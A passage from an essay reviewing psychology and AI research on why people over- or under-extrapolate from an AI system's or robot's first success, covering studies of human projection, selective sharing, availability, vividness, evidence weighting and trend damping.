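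| Predicted success of ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

Participants expected ChatGPT to outperform people at every level of difficulty, but also to do worse on problems that people find harder. As a result, they overestimated its performance on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

The next part of the experiment is closer to a first success. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and then revised their estimate. A success raised their estimates more when the problem they saw was hard for people. In the fitted model, the increase was 0.164 percentage points larger for each additional person in a hundred who failed that problem. Among the problems participants saw ChatGPT solve, about 80 more people in a hundred failed the hard ones than the easy ones, so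 seeing it solve a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve an easy one. When participants saw ChatGPT fail, the effect of difficulty was about half as strong.

This result is harder to interpret because participants always had to predict the outcome of a hard problem, so a success on a hard problem was also a success on a more similar one. Some participants may simply have reasoned from one hard problem to another. Dreyfuss and Raux raise this possibility when they discuss why difficulty mattered less after failures.

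It is also debatable whether the participants were unreasonable. Their estimates were wrong for this version of ChatGPT, but they hadn't seen its record, and someone who knows nothing about a machine has to base a first guess on something. Dreyfuss and Raux say that projection can come from limited information and need not be a simple bias. A fairer test would give people the record and check whether they still went wrong.

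Their adoption experiment comes close to that. It used an easy set of problems and a hard set. People succeeded on 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 per cent of each set. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI and saw each result. They then chose who should handle each set from then on. The best choice was people for the easy set and the AI for the hard one.

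Of the 59 participants whose AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 per cent gave it both the hard and the easy problems. They had in effect concluded that a machine so much better than people at hard problems must also be better at easy ones. Of the 58 whose AI appeared only as a "black box", 15 per cent gave it both sets. In the chatbot group, 55 per cent made the best choice, compared with 73 per cent in the black-box group.

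This is the best experimental evidence that people generalise too far from a machine's successes, and that they do so more when it resembles a person. But the samples are small, and Dreyfuss and Raux chose the success rates to make over-adoption as likely as possible. Most participants in both groups still worked out the right division after 60 results, but a viewer who has seen one video has not had that chance to learn.

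People also expect machines to choose as humans do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants predicted the decisions OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. This supports the idea that people base their expectations of a machine on themselves, though the experiment concerned preferences and not ability.

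### Which tasks seem related

People generalise from one success to only some other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how far this generalisation extends. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 judgements.

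For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. For instance, a correct answer about a television sitcom has little effect on whether people trust a model with arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated their survey on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their estimates.

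Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted a 46 per cent chance that a participant would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one. The survey showed a similar pattern. If people treat robots in the same way, one success changes fewer minds than one failure, and people who expect a laundry robot after seeing a single fold are less typical than they seem.

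Vafa and colleagues also explain how a better model can lead to worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The weaker model's user recognises its limits, asks it ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. The stronger model's user concludes that it can do mathematics, asks it ten questions of each kind and gets ten wrong answers out of thirty.

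Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

To compare eight language models, they scored how well people's expectations would match each model's answers. For a single question the score is

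$$\ell_\alpha = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the person's estimate that it will, and $\alpha$ is the cost of a mistake. An $\alpha$ of 1 suits someone who will use a model that is more likely right than wrong. An $\alpha$ of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99 per cent sure, as they might with medical advice. After rescaling so that scores run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 did best when mistakes were cheap, at 0.569. It did worst of the eight when they were most costly, with 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model.

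Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, but the difference behind this conclusion is small. When $\alpha$ is 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about questions the model then got wrong. That doubt was about 38 per cent for GPT-4 and 39 per cent for Alpaca. The estimates came from BERT, not from people watching these particular models, and covered a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The comparison gives good reason to think that people fail to spot a strong model's weak points, but little evidence that they do worse with strong models than with weak ones.

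### Feats that impress because few people can do them

In an Epoch AI podcast with Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett says that proving theorems impresses us because few people can do it, and that it would feel routine if everyone could. He thinks this biases people towards the wrong tasks, because most of the economy runs on work that nearly anyone can do. He is talking about how much a feat matters to the economy, which is separate from competence.

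Erdil adds that ordinary skills may also be harder to automate. If people differ little in a skill, evolution has probably optimised it, so a machine has to match a very refined design. Wide differences in a skill suggest that evolution has not optimised it.

Erdil uses chess as an example, measuring the range of human skill by how much more computing power and software efficiency machines needed to cross it. Going from a club player's rating of 1200 to a world champion's 2800 took about a 100,000-fold increase in the two combined. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, so Erdil infers that evolution didn't shape them for chess. Barnett contrasts chess with assembling flat-pack furniture, which most people do about equally well.

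The argument is related to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Erdil presents the argument as a tendency and grants that there are counterexamples. Fluent language is one, since nearly everyone has it and language models acquired it early. Practice could also explain some of the pattern. Everyone handles objects from infancy but few people study chess, so people might differ less at chess if they all played it every day.

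If Erdil is right, folding a shirt deserves more credit than it gets, because it is the kind of skill that is hard for machines. But the rest of the laundry requires the same kind of skill, so each remaining task may be about as hard as folding, and the viewer would be wrong to think that the robot had finished the difficult part.

Human projection doesn't explain this viewer very well either. Folding a shirt is easy for a person, and in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, successes on easy tasks shifted people's expectations least. The theory fits better when a machine wins at chess or passes a difficult exam. To explain the laundry forecast, we would have to assume that the viewer knows robots normally can't fold clothes, or that he sees two arms and a shirt and thinks of a housekeeper, as in Brooks's account.

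### How far AI abilities go together

Generalising from one task to another is justified when the abilities go together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared the results of dozens of public language models on a set of standard tests. A single dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation between models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the results better than one.

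These correlations substantially support generalising, and they are compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's results. Dreyfuss and Raux compared problems within one system and found that its failures didn't follow how hard people find the problems, whereas the correlations compare systems with one another. A group of models may all fail on the same problems, including some that people find easy. Each model would then look erratic to a human observer, even though the models' ranking hardly changes from test to test. Dreyfuss and Raux note that researchers have not settled whether AI systems keep a consistent ranking across all kinds of task.

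A strong correlation between two tests also means only that the model that does better on one will probably do better on the other. It doesn't show how well a model that succeeds on one will do on the other. Suppose that, among ten laundry robots, the best at folding are also the best at sorting, but even the best sorter puts only one sock in fifty in the right pile. A new folding record wouldn't mean that useful sorting was close. The correlations also come mainly from written tests, and none of them covers sorting laundry.

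Whether success on one task predicts success on others also depends on how the system achieved it. Larger models trained on more text tend to improve at many things at once, which is probably why scores on different tests rise together. Special training for one task gives much less reason to expect gains on others. Erdil's comparison of mathematics with long-term planning shows how uneven progress can be. He says that within five years models went from worse than nearly all human programmers to among the best in competitions, while their ability to carry out a plan improved far more slowly. The Claude model of the time could explain how to complete the video game *Pokémon Red*, but took about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

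Uneven performance causes the most trouble when users can't see it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a discovery problem, in which an AI system's value depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the tasks where it is reliable. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Those consultants had used AI themselves, unlike someone who has only watched a demonstration.

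### One silly mistake

The rule that makes people overrate a machine after it succeeds at a hard task can also make them dismiss it after it fails at an easy one. In the housekeeping example, one badly folded shirt reduced the chance that the applicant was skilled from 50 to 17 per cent. That inference is reasonable for a person, but a machine that fails at something simple may still be excellent at something difficult.

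Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. One group saw only understandable errors and the other saw only strange ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds of error as equally useless. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where in the car to install the seat is an understandable error, while an answer about the best brand of baby food is a strange one.

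The strange errors reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's performance by 80 per cent more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39 per cent of those who had seen strange errors asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Yet parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers highly useful, so many who declined the link were probably making a mistake.

Other research has found that people stop using simple algorithms after seeing even minor errors, and judge them more harshly than human advisers who err, a pattern called algorithm aversion. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard tasks do. They showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed,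 either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent prize for each success.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids differed by only about one cent depending on which diagrams the tool had failed on, which is small enough to be chance. But errors on simple diagrams did more to lower participants' opinion of how useful AI is in general.

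The Ability Model can produce this result, even though it looks like evidence against human projection. Everyone saw the same ten diagrams, so those who saw the tool fail on the simplest ones also saw it succeed on the most complex. These failures and successes can cancel out, as they do in the housekeeping example. An applicant who spoils the shirt but irons the blouse properly has a 50 per cent chance of being skilled, and so does one who folds the shirt neatly but spoils the blouse. When the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, as in that example, only the number of successes affects the estimate of ability. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment on beliefs, however, participants saw only one result, so no other result could offset it.

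If the shirt-folding laboratory had posted all twenty attempts, many viewers might have concluded that the robot was hopeless, just as an employer would be unlikely to hire a person who ruined nineteen shirts out of twenty.

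## How vivid and recent experience enters a forecast

The laboratory posted one of twenty attempts, so the viewer had a distorted record before he began to think about it. His memory of the video and the weight he gives it can distort his forecast further, though some of these effects make people expect too little.

### Which results people see

Most people know a new AI system mainly through results that somebody chose to show them. Companies demonstrate their best outputs, and users post the ones that surprised them. Suppose 10,000 people each ask a new video generator for one clip, and 1 per cent of the clips are good. If half of the people who get a good clip share it, but only one in a thousand of those who get a bad clip does, they will share about 50 good clips and 10 bad ones. About 83 per cent of the shared clips will then be good.

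| Good clips among all clips | Good clips among shared clips |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 10% | 98% |
| 50% | 99.8% |

People who follow the generator through shared clips will therefore see nearly all of the improvement while it still fails 99 times in 100. The later rise in its success rate from 1 to 50 per cent matters far more to people who want to use it, but hardly shows in the clips.

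The sharing rates here are invented, but any large preference for sharing successes has a similar effect. It explains why a first step looks bigger than it is, but not why people would expect a second, larger step. If anything, someone who believes the generator already succeeds five times in six has less improvement left to predict.

### What people remember

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) used ten studies to test the availability shortcut, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The shortcut usually works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes the examples memorable.

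In their best-known study, 152 people judged whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful repeat with about 2,900 participants.

The error is real, but recall may not cause it. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and Tversky and Kahneman took their five from those eight. Someone who assumes that consonants are more common in first place will be right about most consonants and wrong about these five, without trying to recall any words.

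Their study of famous names is better evidence. Participants heard a list naming 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Some then wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. A separate group judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of 99 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

Later researchers tested whether people judge by the number of examples they recall or by how easy the examples feel to recall. In a typical experiment, people who had to list twelve occasions when they had been assertive found this hard, and afterwards rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to list six. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can fully explain 200 significant results of this kind, and that the only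 registered replication supports this explanation. Both accounts predict that the viewer will overestimate the robot's reliability, because he can recall one success and no failures.

Memory can also mislead people about what usually follows a first success. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who notices that nearly all the suicidal patients he can remember were severely depressed, and who concludes that a depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide, though only a minority do. Someone who thinks of the aeroplane and the telephone may similarly conclude that a first success usually leads to a technology people use, because every technology now in use had a first success. In the earlier example of forty household tasks, robots had a first success at all forty in a laboratory, but eventually did only two reliably in people's homes.

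### Imagining the finished robot

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when an event seems too unusual for past cases to help, people make up a story that leads to it and judge its likelihood by how plausible the story is. These stories tend to be simple and to assume that most things stay as they are, and a compelling one makes others harder to think of. A viewer who pictures the robot moving from the table to the laundry basket may never picture a company running out of money. Tversky and Kahneman offered this as speculation to guide further research and did not test it in their experiments.

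Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference.

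Imagining success made one particular outcome seem likelier to the football students, but it did not change their predictions of the team's season record. If the same holds for robots, a video could make people more likely to agree that robots will do the laundry by 2029 without changing their estimate of next year's success rate. A researcher who asked only one of these questions could easily misjudge whether the video had changed people's forecasts.

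The outcomes people easily imagine may also be too modest. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of flood plains, where managers seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what should concern them. In one of their own experiments, they gave people five seconds to estimate a product, shown to one group as $8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$ and to another in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Their explanation is that people work out the first few steps and extrapolate from there. Larger first steps led to higher estimates, consistent with the claim about first successes, but even the higher median was about an eighteenth of the correct answer.

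### Whether vividness persuades

Psychologists have had trouble showing that a video changes more minds than a table of success rates, even though it seems obvious that it would. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and called the effect of vividness "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*).

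Blondé and Girandola then combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Each compared a message made vivid by pictures, personal stories or concrete language with a duller version. On average, the vivid messages had an effect of 0.31 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.39 on intentions. An effect of 0.31 means a random person who received the vivid message has about a 59 per cent chance of being more favourable than a random person who received the duller one. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

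Even this may be too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, the effect on attitudes fell to 0.17, which makes that chance about 55 per cent. They also left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which tends to remove failures. Their plots of the results were lopsided in the way publication bias would make them. A statistical test for such bias fell just short of significance, so their conclusion that bias was unlikely is a generous one.

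Their analysis offers some evidence that memory plays a role, because vividness had larger effects in experiments where participants recalled more of the message. But only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions measured recall. One earlier experiment found that vividness had an effect only after a delay, while another found that it changed people's judgements, but not through memory.

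Vividness can also make a message less persuasive. In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) presented messages on two social issues as if participants had come across them by accident. People remembered less of the vivid versions and found them less persuasive, apparently because the colourful language and metaphors got in the way of the argument. Many people also come across robot videos by accident, but a video of a robot folding a shirt has no separate argument for the pictures to obscure.

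None of these studies measured technological forecasts, and they give little reason to think the viewer would have forecast more carefully if he had read about the same single fold instead of watching it. The bigger problem is probably that he saw only one attempt.

### How striking the evidence is and how much there is

Griffin and Tversky's *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) separates the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme or striking it is, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is or how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, for example, the warmth of the praise is its strength and the credibility of the writer is part of its weight (Tversky, *Decision Under Conflict*, 1992). Griffin and Tversky hypothesize that people focus on strength and make too little allowance for weight.

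One of their experiments used a coin that lands on one side 60 per cent of the time when spun. Participants didn't know whether it favoured heads or tails, and had to judge this from a series of spins. If both possibilities are equally likely at the start, then after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds that the coin favours heads are

$$\frac{P(\text{favours heads})}{P(\text{favours tails})} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{h-t}$$

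Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. Three heads in three spins give odds of $1.5^3$, or a 77 per cent chance that the coin favours heads. Ten heads in seventeen spins give the same chance, because ten minus seven is also three. The perfect record made the median participant too confident, at about 85 per cent, while the longer but less impressive record left the median participant not confident enough, at only about 60 per cent.

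People who work with statistics can also misjudge how much evidence they need. Cook (2018), in *making sense of a probability problem in the wsj*, describes how Victor Haghani and two colleagues asked several hundred acquaintances in finance how many flips it would take to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which of two coins is fair and which lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The median quick guess was 40, and nearly a third of them said fewer than 10. The answer given was 143. Cook has reservations about how the problem was posed, but agrees that finding the better of two options takes longer than most people suppose.

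A flawless fold on video is strong evidence with little weight, so this theory predicts that the viewer will be too confident. If a later robot's success rate rises from 40 to 42 per cent, measured over 10,000 shirts each year, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the gain looks small, so the theory predicts that people will be too slow to believe it. The same habit could therefore lead someone to over-extrapolate from a first success and under-extrapolate from a long, steady trend. This is the most useful idea in the psychological research for explaining both errors. However, it predicts how confident people will be in a conclusion, and someone can be too sure that a robot has improved without expecting it to improve ten times more.

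### Reading the odds and trying for yourself

A person can learn that a robot succeeds in folding only one shirt in twenty by reading the figure or by watching it try. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev compared these two ways of learning about rare events in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One group read the odds of two gambles. The other group wasn't told the odds but could draw outcomes from each gamble as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

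One choice was between 3 points for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 32 points. Of those who read the odds, 48 per cent took the gamble, compared with 20 per cent of those who learned them by drawing outcomes. People behaved as though a rare event were more likely than it was when they read its odds, and less likely than it was when they drew outcomes.

Part of the reason is that people drew only about fifteen outcomes in total. With seven draws from a gamble that pays one time in ten, the chance of never seeing the prize is $0.9^7$, or 48 per cent. Someone who never saw the prize isn't misjudging the outcomes they did see. Later draws also predicted people's choices better than earlier ones did, which suggests that people gave recent outcomes more weight.

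Onlookers and users may therefore judge a new capability differently. If a robot succeeds at folding a shirt one time in twenty, someone who tries it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing only failures and may decide that it can't fold shirts. Someone who knows the robot only from shared videos may think it hardly ever fails. If it succeeds on the user's tenth attempt, giving more weight to recent outcomes would raise the user's estimate again. Researchers studying how people react to a first success would need to record whether each person had used the system and the order of successes and failures.

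### Developers who thought they were faster

Long experience with a tool doesn't guarantee an accurate idea of what it does. METR tested this in a randomised study published in July 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether to allow AI tools on each task. The developers forecast the tools' effect before they started and estimated it again afterwards.

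| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

Weeks of direct experience changed the developers' estimate by only four percentage points, though the true effect was in the opposite direction. One possible explanation, which the study doesn't establish, is that a minute in which the AI writes a whole function is more memorable than the time spent waiting for it and correcting its work. Writing code with AI may also feel quicker because it takes less effort, so the developers may have reported saved effort as saved time. The result doesn't show over-extrapolation, because they were judging a present effect, not forecasting further progress.

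The measured slowdown was uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent more time, and it applied to the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger study later that year. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first study now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (the interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

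METR considered these later figures unreliable. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. Those may have been the tasks where AI helped most, so the study probably understated the benefit. The developers in the first study had misjudged their own speed, but anyone who expected the slowdown to last would probably also have been wrong within about a year.

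### Getting used to a new ability

Excitement about a new ability often fades quickly. A programmer who was amused by a chatbot's mistakes two years ago may be exasperated by much rarer ones today, because she now relies on it. If she spends her day dealing with the remaining flaws, she may overlook how many have gone and expect too little from the next version. In 1843, Lovelace described a similar swing from overrating to undervaluing, but the evidence that it happens with AI is mostly people's accounts of their own reactions.

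Research on choice suggests a mechanism. Tversky reports that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that in choices about money and goods a loss counts for about twice as much as an equal gain. When no robot can fold a shirt, the reference point is failure, so every successful fold is a gain. Once people expect the robot to succeed, a successful fold is no longer a gain and a failed one is a loss. A robot that folds 49 shirts out of 50 could then annoy its owner more than the first robot annoyed anyone by failing 19 times. This example applies the theory well beyond the choices Tversky studied.

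What people share also changes. Suppose 90 per cent of the video generator's clips are now good. Good clips no longer surprise anyone, so only one in a thousand of the people who get one shares it, while half of those who get a bad clip post it as a joke. The 10,000 users will share about 9 good clips and 500 bad ones. Someone who sees only shared clips will see 98 per cent failures, although the generator is far better than it was when most shared clips were successes.

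People surveyed soon after a first success could therefore expect too much, and the same people might expect too little a year later. Researchers could check this by studying how people have reacted to reasoning models and coding agents since 2024.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Paying people to be accurate did not help much in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Payment had no effect on the letter judgements. In another problem, people looked at a grid with six rows, each containing five Xs and one O, and imagined paths that passed through one symbol in each row. They had to say whether more paths contained six Xs or five Xs and an O. The correct answer is five Xs and an O, but 54 of 73 people chose six Xs. When Tversky and Kahneman promised a dollar for the right answer, 38 of 50 people still got it wrong.

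Changing how they presented the problem worked far better. Tversky and Kahneman described a deck in which five-sixths of the cards carry an X and the rest an O, and asked about the results of dealing six cards. This is mathematically the same problem, but 71 out of 82 people now judged five Xs and an O more common than six Xs. The new version stated the overall proportion and showed no individual paths, so the result gives some support to the idea that laboratories should publish success rates next to their videos. But Tversky and Kahneman explained the improvement by saying that people had switched to another shortcut, representativeness, and picked the result that looked most like the deck. That shortcut happened to give the right answer here but could mislead people on other problems.

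Considering why a forecast might be wrong also helps. In experiments with two-choice questions, people's confidence matched their accuracy better when they wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong. Writing down only a reason in its favour did not improve the match. Before giving a probability, the viewer could ask why there might be no laundry robot in three years.

The closest test of starting from base rates comes from forecasting tournaments on world politics. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with untrained forecasters. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases and begin with their base rate, but it also taught other techniques, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to base rates. Political forecasters can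 also usually count past elections or wars, whereas after a capability's first success people often disagree about which past cases are comparable.

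## How people extend a trend, and why they often fall short

The viewer in the shirt example saw only one video. If the laboratory had also published the robot's results for every year, he could have made a forecast by extending the series. Psychologists have given thousands of people tasks like this, and when the numbers rise steeply, most people forecast too little growth. These findings are the strongest evidence against the claim that people expect too much.

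### Starting low and adjusting too little

One way people fall short is by anchoring, which means starting from a partial answer and adjusting it too little. Tversky and Kahneman gave an example in 1974, in which people estimated the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimates were 512 when the numbers were in ascending order and 2,250 when they were in descending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

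| Numbers multiplied so far | Total in ascending order | Total in descending order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 56 |
| 3 | 6 | 336 |
| 4 | 24 | 1,680 |
| 5 | 120 | 6,720 |
| 6 | 720 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 40,320 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 40,320 |

Someone multiplying the numbers from 1 to 8 in ascending order reaches 24 after the first four. The last step added 18, and adding 18 for each of the four remaining numbers gives only 96. The last step also multiplied the total by 4, and multiplying by 4 four more times gives 6,144. This is still too low because the multipliers keep rising. The last four numbers together multiply the total by 1,680, which gives 40,320.

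Someone who multiplies the first three numbers in descending order gets 336, and the last step added 280. Adding 280 five more times gives 1,736, which is fairly close to the median answer. But the last step also multiplied the total by 6, and doing that five more times gives about 2.6 million, or 65 times the correct answer. A large early step could have led people to overshoot by far, but half of the participants answered 2,250 or less, so at least half did not overshoot at all.

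Anything that grows starts below the level it will reach, so a forecaster who anchors on its present level and adjusts too little will forecast too little growth. Anchoring makes a forecast too high only when the forecaster starts from a high number, like the thousand shirts a day in the press release.

### Why people flatten trends

Trend damping means forecasting a flatter trend than the data show. If a shop's sales have been rising or falling by 10 a month, people might forecast a change of only 7 a month in the same direction. Researchers have found this repeatedly, but they disagree about the cause. Harvey and Reimers (2013) tested three explanations in *Trend Damping*.

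The oldest explanation is that people start from the latest figure, or from the average of the whole series, and adjust too little for the trend.

Damping could also be an artefact of the experiments. Participants usually forecast many series in one session, some rising and some falling. If they pull each forecast towards the average of the trends they have seen, which may be nearly flat, they will flatten the steep ones. This can be a sensible response to uncertain data. Let $s$ be the slope a forecaster sees in the data and $\bar{s}$ the slope she expects from experience of other series. She might then forecast a slope of

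$$\hat{s} = w s + (1-w)\,\bar{s}$$

where $w$, a number between 0 and 1, is how far she trusts the data. Suppose she expects sales to rise by 3 a month and sets $w$ at 0.7. When the data show a rise of 6 a month, she forecasts 5.1, which is damping. When they show a rise of 1, she forecasts 1.6, which is anti-damping, a forecast steeper than the data. If the figures jump about so much that she lowers $w$ to 0.5, her forecasts become 4.5 and 2, so both effects grow.

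Harvey and Reimers's own explanation, adaptation, follows the same reasoning, except that people base the slope they expect on experience outside the laboratory. Animal populations, tumours and sales of new technologies tend to follow S-curves as resources run out, and people who have learned this expect a steep trend to flatten.

Damping a trend, which means forecasting that it will flatten, often improves accuracy. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie compared two versions of a statistical forecasting method on 1,001 real series and found that the version that damped trends forecast the more distant future better. A later comparison on 3,003 series confirmed this. In experiments on damping, however, researchers usually generate the numbers from a trend that continues unchanged, so damping makes participants' forecasts less accurate, even though it may help them elsewhere. A forecast that falls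 short of the trend in the data may therefore still be rational, but it can also be badly wrong, as the official solar power forecasts were.

### Harvey and Reimers's experiments

Anti-damping, in which people add too much for the trend, distinguishes between these explanations because insufficient adjustment can only make people add too little.

In the first experiment, each participant saw 20 charts of a company's sales over 50 sessions and clicked on the screen to forecast the next eight. The analysis covered 662 people. Apart from random scatter, the height of each curve in pixels was

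$$y = 50 + 300\left(\frac{x}{50}\right)^{k}$$

where $x$ is the session and $k$ sets the shape. Every curve reached 350 pixels at the fiftieth session. One with a $k$ of 0.2 had almost levelled off by then and would rise only 9 pixels over the next eight sessions, while one with a $k$ of 2 was accelerating and would rise by 104.

People forecast too little growth for most of the steeper curves and too much for the curves that were levelling off. More scatter in the data made both errors larger. One group saw accelerating curves mixed with flatter ones, while another saw only accelerating curves. Two curves were shown to both groups, and the group that saw only accelerating curves forecast higher values for them.

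In the second experiment, 243 participants forecast straight lines and were paid about a dollar each, with a bonus for the most accurate tenth. They made much the same errors, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. One group saw slopes from 0.6 to 3.8 pixels per session, and its forecasts were too steep for the two shallowest lines and too flat for the steepest. A second group saw slopes from 3.0 to 6.2, and its forecasts were too flat for the two steepest. Both groups saw a slope of 3.0, which was fairly steep for the first group and the shallowest for the second. The second group forecast it as steeper than the first group did.

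Both results could still have arisen because people saw a mixture of trends, so in the third experiment each person forecast a single series. Forecasts from the 965 people in the analysis showed damping for straight and accelerating trends, and weaker anti-damping for curves that were levelling off. No other series in the session could have caused this, so Harvey and Reimers conclude that people come to the task with expectations about normal growth.

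A weakness of this account is that Harvey and Reimers infer what growth people are used to from the same forecasts they want to explain, and almost any mixture of damping and anti-damping would fit some set of expectations. An experiment that Keren published in 1983 provides more independent support. He asked people in Canada and Israel to continue series of food prices that were rising exponentially. Both groups' forecasts were too low, but the Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, fell short by much less.

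### What adaptation predicts after a first success

Suppose the robot tries to fold a hundred shirts each year, and over five years it folds 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.2 shirts a year. A viewer used to phones and video games, which improve noticeably every year, might expect a gain of 2 shirts a year. If he gives this expectation and the data equal weight, he will forecast a gain of 1.1, more than five times the slope of the data. A viewer used to washing machines, which change little from year to year, might expect a gain of 0.1 and, with the same weighting, would forecast 0.15.

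The adaptation account therefore predicts anti-damping after a first success among people who are used to fast progress. This prediction is the strongest support for the claim in the research on trends. The effect should be largest when the data are least informative, because forecasters with little data have to rely more on their expectations.

Even if this theory is right, the first viewer may not be making a mistake. If robots usually improve as quickly as phones, his forecast is better than the straight line. He over-extrapolates only if phones are a poor comparison for a robot that handles cloth. The theory also doesn't predict which comparison people will choose. And every series in Harvey and Reimers's experiments had an underlying trend from the beginning, so none resembled a long run of zeros followed by a one.

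### Following a trend month by month

An engineer sees her robot's results arrive one at a time, while an outsider usually sees them all together on a chart. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this difference affects forecasts. It showed 1,620 people the average monthly earnings in a company over four years, which either rose or fell by about £21 a month or stayed level. Some participants saw all 48 months at once. Others clicked through them one by one, with either the earlier months still on the screen or only the latest one visible. Everyone then forecast earnings for the next month.

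All three groups damped the trends, but people who clicked through the months did so less. For rising earnings, those who clicked through with the earlier months still on the screen gave forecasts about £245 higher on average than people who saw the whole chart. When the earlier months did not stay on the screen, the difference was about £143. Kusev and colleagues attribute these differences to what each group anchored on. People who clicked through started from the latest figure, about £4,000, while people who saw the whole chart gave more weight to its average, about £3,500.

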